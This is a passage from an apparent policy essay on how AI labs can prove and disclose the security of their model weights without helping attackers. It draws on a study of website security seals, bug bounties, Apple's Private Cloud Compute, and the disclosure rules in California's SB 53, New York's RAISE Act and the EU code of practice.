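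Test results are more convincing if the lab says how many teams tried and how good they were. If a serious flaw exists and each team has a 30% chance of finding it, one team will miss it 70% of the time, but ten independent teams will all miss it only about 3% of the time. Teams with similar training tend to miss the same things, so their ten failures are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be. Claims about resisting a leading intelligence service are the hardest to prove, because hardly anyone outside government can test a lab the way such a service would attack it.

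A bug bounty attracts people who want money or credit and are willing to report what they find. OpenAI reportedly paid $6,500 to the researchers who broke in through its forum. That was a good deal for the company, but someone who could sell its weights to a government wouldn't have accepted it. An unclaimed reward also doesn't prove that a product is secure. Under Bitfi's terms, for example, researchers could take control of the wallet without winning anything.

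A lab can safely publish the design of its encryption, because good encryption stays secure as long as the key is secret, even if the method is public. It can't be as open about how it watches for intruders, since they would learn what to avoid. Outsiders also have to trust that the lab built what it described. Apple addressed this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run some of its AI features, by publishing the software for researchers to inspect. Users' devices send data only to servers that can prove they run the published software. This is designed to protect users' data, but a lab might be able to adapt the idea for the servers that hold its weights.

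### What a missing seal reveals

Online shops provide the clearest example of proof of security that helps attackers. Many display a seal from a security company that regularly scans their websites for weaknesses. *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) examined ten companies that sold such seals and 8,302 websites that used them.

The seals were very weak evidence that a site was secure. The researchers built an online shop with 12 deliberate security problems and bought or got free trials of seals from eight of the companies. The best scanner found fewer than half of the problems it was meant to look for, and two scanners found none. The researchers also attacked nine real sites with seals, with permission, for up to eight hours each. Seven had severe weaknesses. The researchers found a flaw in one site before testing began, when an apostrophe in their message asking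 for permission caused a database error.

A dishonest site owner could also pass the scan without fixing anything. The scans came from recognisable internet addresses, so the researchers could add two lines to their server's settings to show the scanners a harmless page instead of the vulnerable shop. In Spence's terms, a weak site could send the signal as easily as a strong one.

Attackers could learn more from a seal's disappearance. When a scan found a weakness and the owner didn't fix it in time, most seal companies hid the seal. Ordinary shoppers saw nothing unusual, but a program that checked the sites every day could spot the change. Over two months, the seals on 333 sites appeared or disappeared. An attacker could then buy a seal for their own site, record the tests that the scanner ran on it, and repeat them on the vulnerable site to find the flaw.

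Van Goethem and colleagues saw no complete solution. Removing the seal from a site with a security problem helps attackers, but leaving it up misleads shoppers. Giving owners a few days to fix the problem before the seal comes down reduces this conflict if they use the time. Some companies gave no grace period, perhaps because they thought this made their seals stricter, but it made their clients less safe.

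AI labs would face the same conflict if they advertised a security rating that an auditor could withdraw at any time. Attackers would learn that there was a problem on the day the rating was withdrawn. An auditor could avoid this by reporting on a fixed date each year and giving the lab time to fix problems first, but customers would then rely on a verdict that could be months old.

### When the law makes every lab speak

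A legally required description of a lab's security reveals less about its models than a voluntary one. If every large developer publishes a security policy, attackers can't infer that a lab has something unusually valuable just because it has published one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train very large models. They must publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

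New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach to weight security and redaction but gives developers less time to report serious incidents.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose large-scale risks must set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker they mean to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They send their full safety and security framework to the EU's AI Office. Where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, they also publish a summary that leaves out details that would weaken security or reveal sensitive business information.

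SB 53 also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But if a lab gained $2 million from one false claim and had a 20% chance of paying the maximum, its expected fine would be only $200,000, which wouldn't be enough to stop it. Employees who know the truth and customers who might leave are probably a stronger check.

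Disclosures required by law can still give attackers clues. Under SB 53, a lab that makes a significant change to its framework has to publish and explain the change within 30 days, so a sudden tightening of weight security could suggest that a new model has crossed a threshold. Because labs must review their frameworks every year, they could save changes for that review when safety allows. If the framework sets only minimum protections, a lab can also strengthen its security immediately without rewriting it. Redactions can give clues too, because if only one lab blacks out its section on insiders, attackers may suspect a weakness there.

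### Choosing the words and the moment

In the models, a lab does better if it hardens a system before announcing what the new model can do. Suppose an attacker tries once every ten days, with a 5% chance of success before the upgrade and 1% afterwards. If the lab announces a valuable model 60 days before it finishes the upgrade, six attempts give him a 26% chance of getting the weights. If it finishes the upgrade first, six attempts give him about a 6% chance. A lab that hardens first may pay for protection the model turns out not to need. It may also keep the public waiting for news of a dangerous capability, which is harder to justify the longer the work takes. Telling the government privately in the meantime would reduce that problem.

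If a lab protects all of its models to the same standard, attackers can't use the level of protection to pick out the valuable one. Powell's result about hiding a weak site is similar. The drawback is that security rules slow down work on harmless models too. If they take 5% of 400 researchers' time, the lab loses the equivalent of 20 people. It would lose less time by applying the top standard only to unreleased models, whose value attackers can't easily judge for themselves.

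A lab can name the attackers its protection should stop without describing the layout of its defenses, as Anthropic did for ASL-3. Customers and most thieves then learn what they need to know, but stronger attackers also learn where the protection ends. Claiming to stop "at least" a certain class of attacker doesn't entirely avoid this, since attackers will suspect that the lab would have claimed more if it could. Still, a vague claim would give customers less to hold the lab to.

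Labs should avoid absolute words such as "unhackable", which encourage people to try to disprove them, as happened with Bitfi. An absolute claim about a lab's compliance with its own framework could also create legal problems in California. Modest claims make duller advertising, though, and journalists may exaggerate them anyway.

Rivals could also announce upgrades together, which would reduce the risk of diverting attackers from one lab to another. A joint announcement might hide which lab prompted the upgrade. If five labs tighten security on the same day because one of them has a dangerous new model, an attacker who can't tell them apart will give each a 20% chance of having it. Usually, though, he will have some idea which lab it is from benchmark scores or gossip. The announcement would have to wait for the slowest lab, and competition lawyers would want to check what the companies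 had agreed. An outside auditor should check all the labs first, because a lab that wasn't ready would gain undeserved credibility from the others.

Most of this advice is about telling attackers less, and the public has reason to object. If somebody steals a dangerous model, much of the harm may fall on people who had no say in how the lab protected it. Secrecy also hides bad security at least as well as it hides good security. OpenAI's 2023 breach stayed out of the news for more than a year, and in that time customers and lawmakers couldn't ask what the company had done about it. Labs could publish incidents and test results after fixing the weaknesses, with a deadline so that they can't put off publishing forever by leaving the repairs unfinished. That would give attackers little they could use, although the public would still learn about each weakness too late to influence how the lab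 dealt with it.
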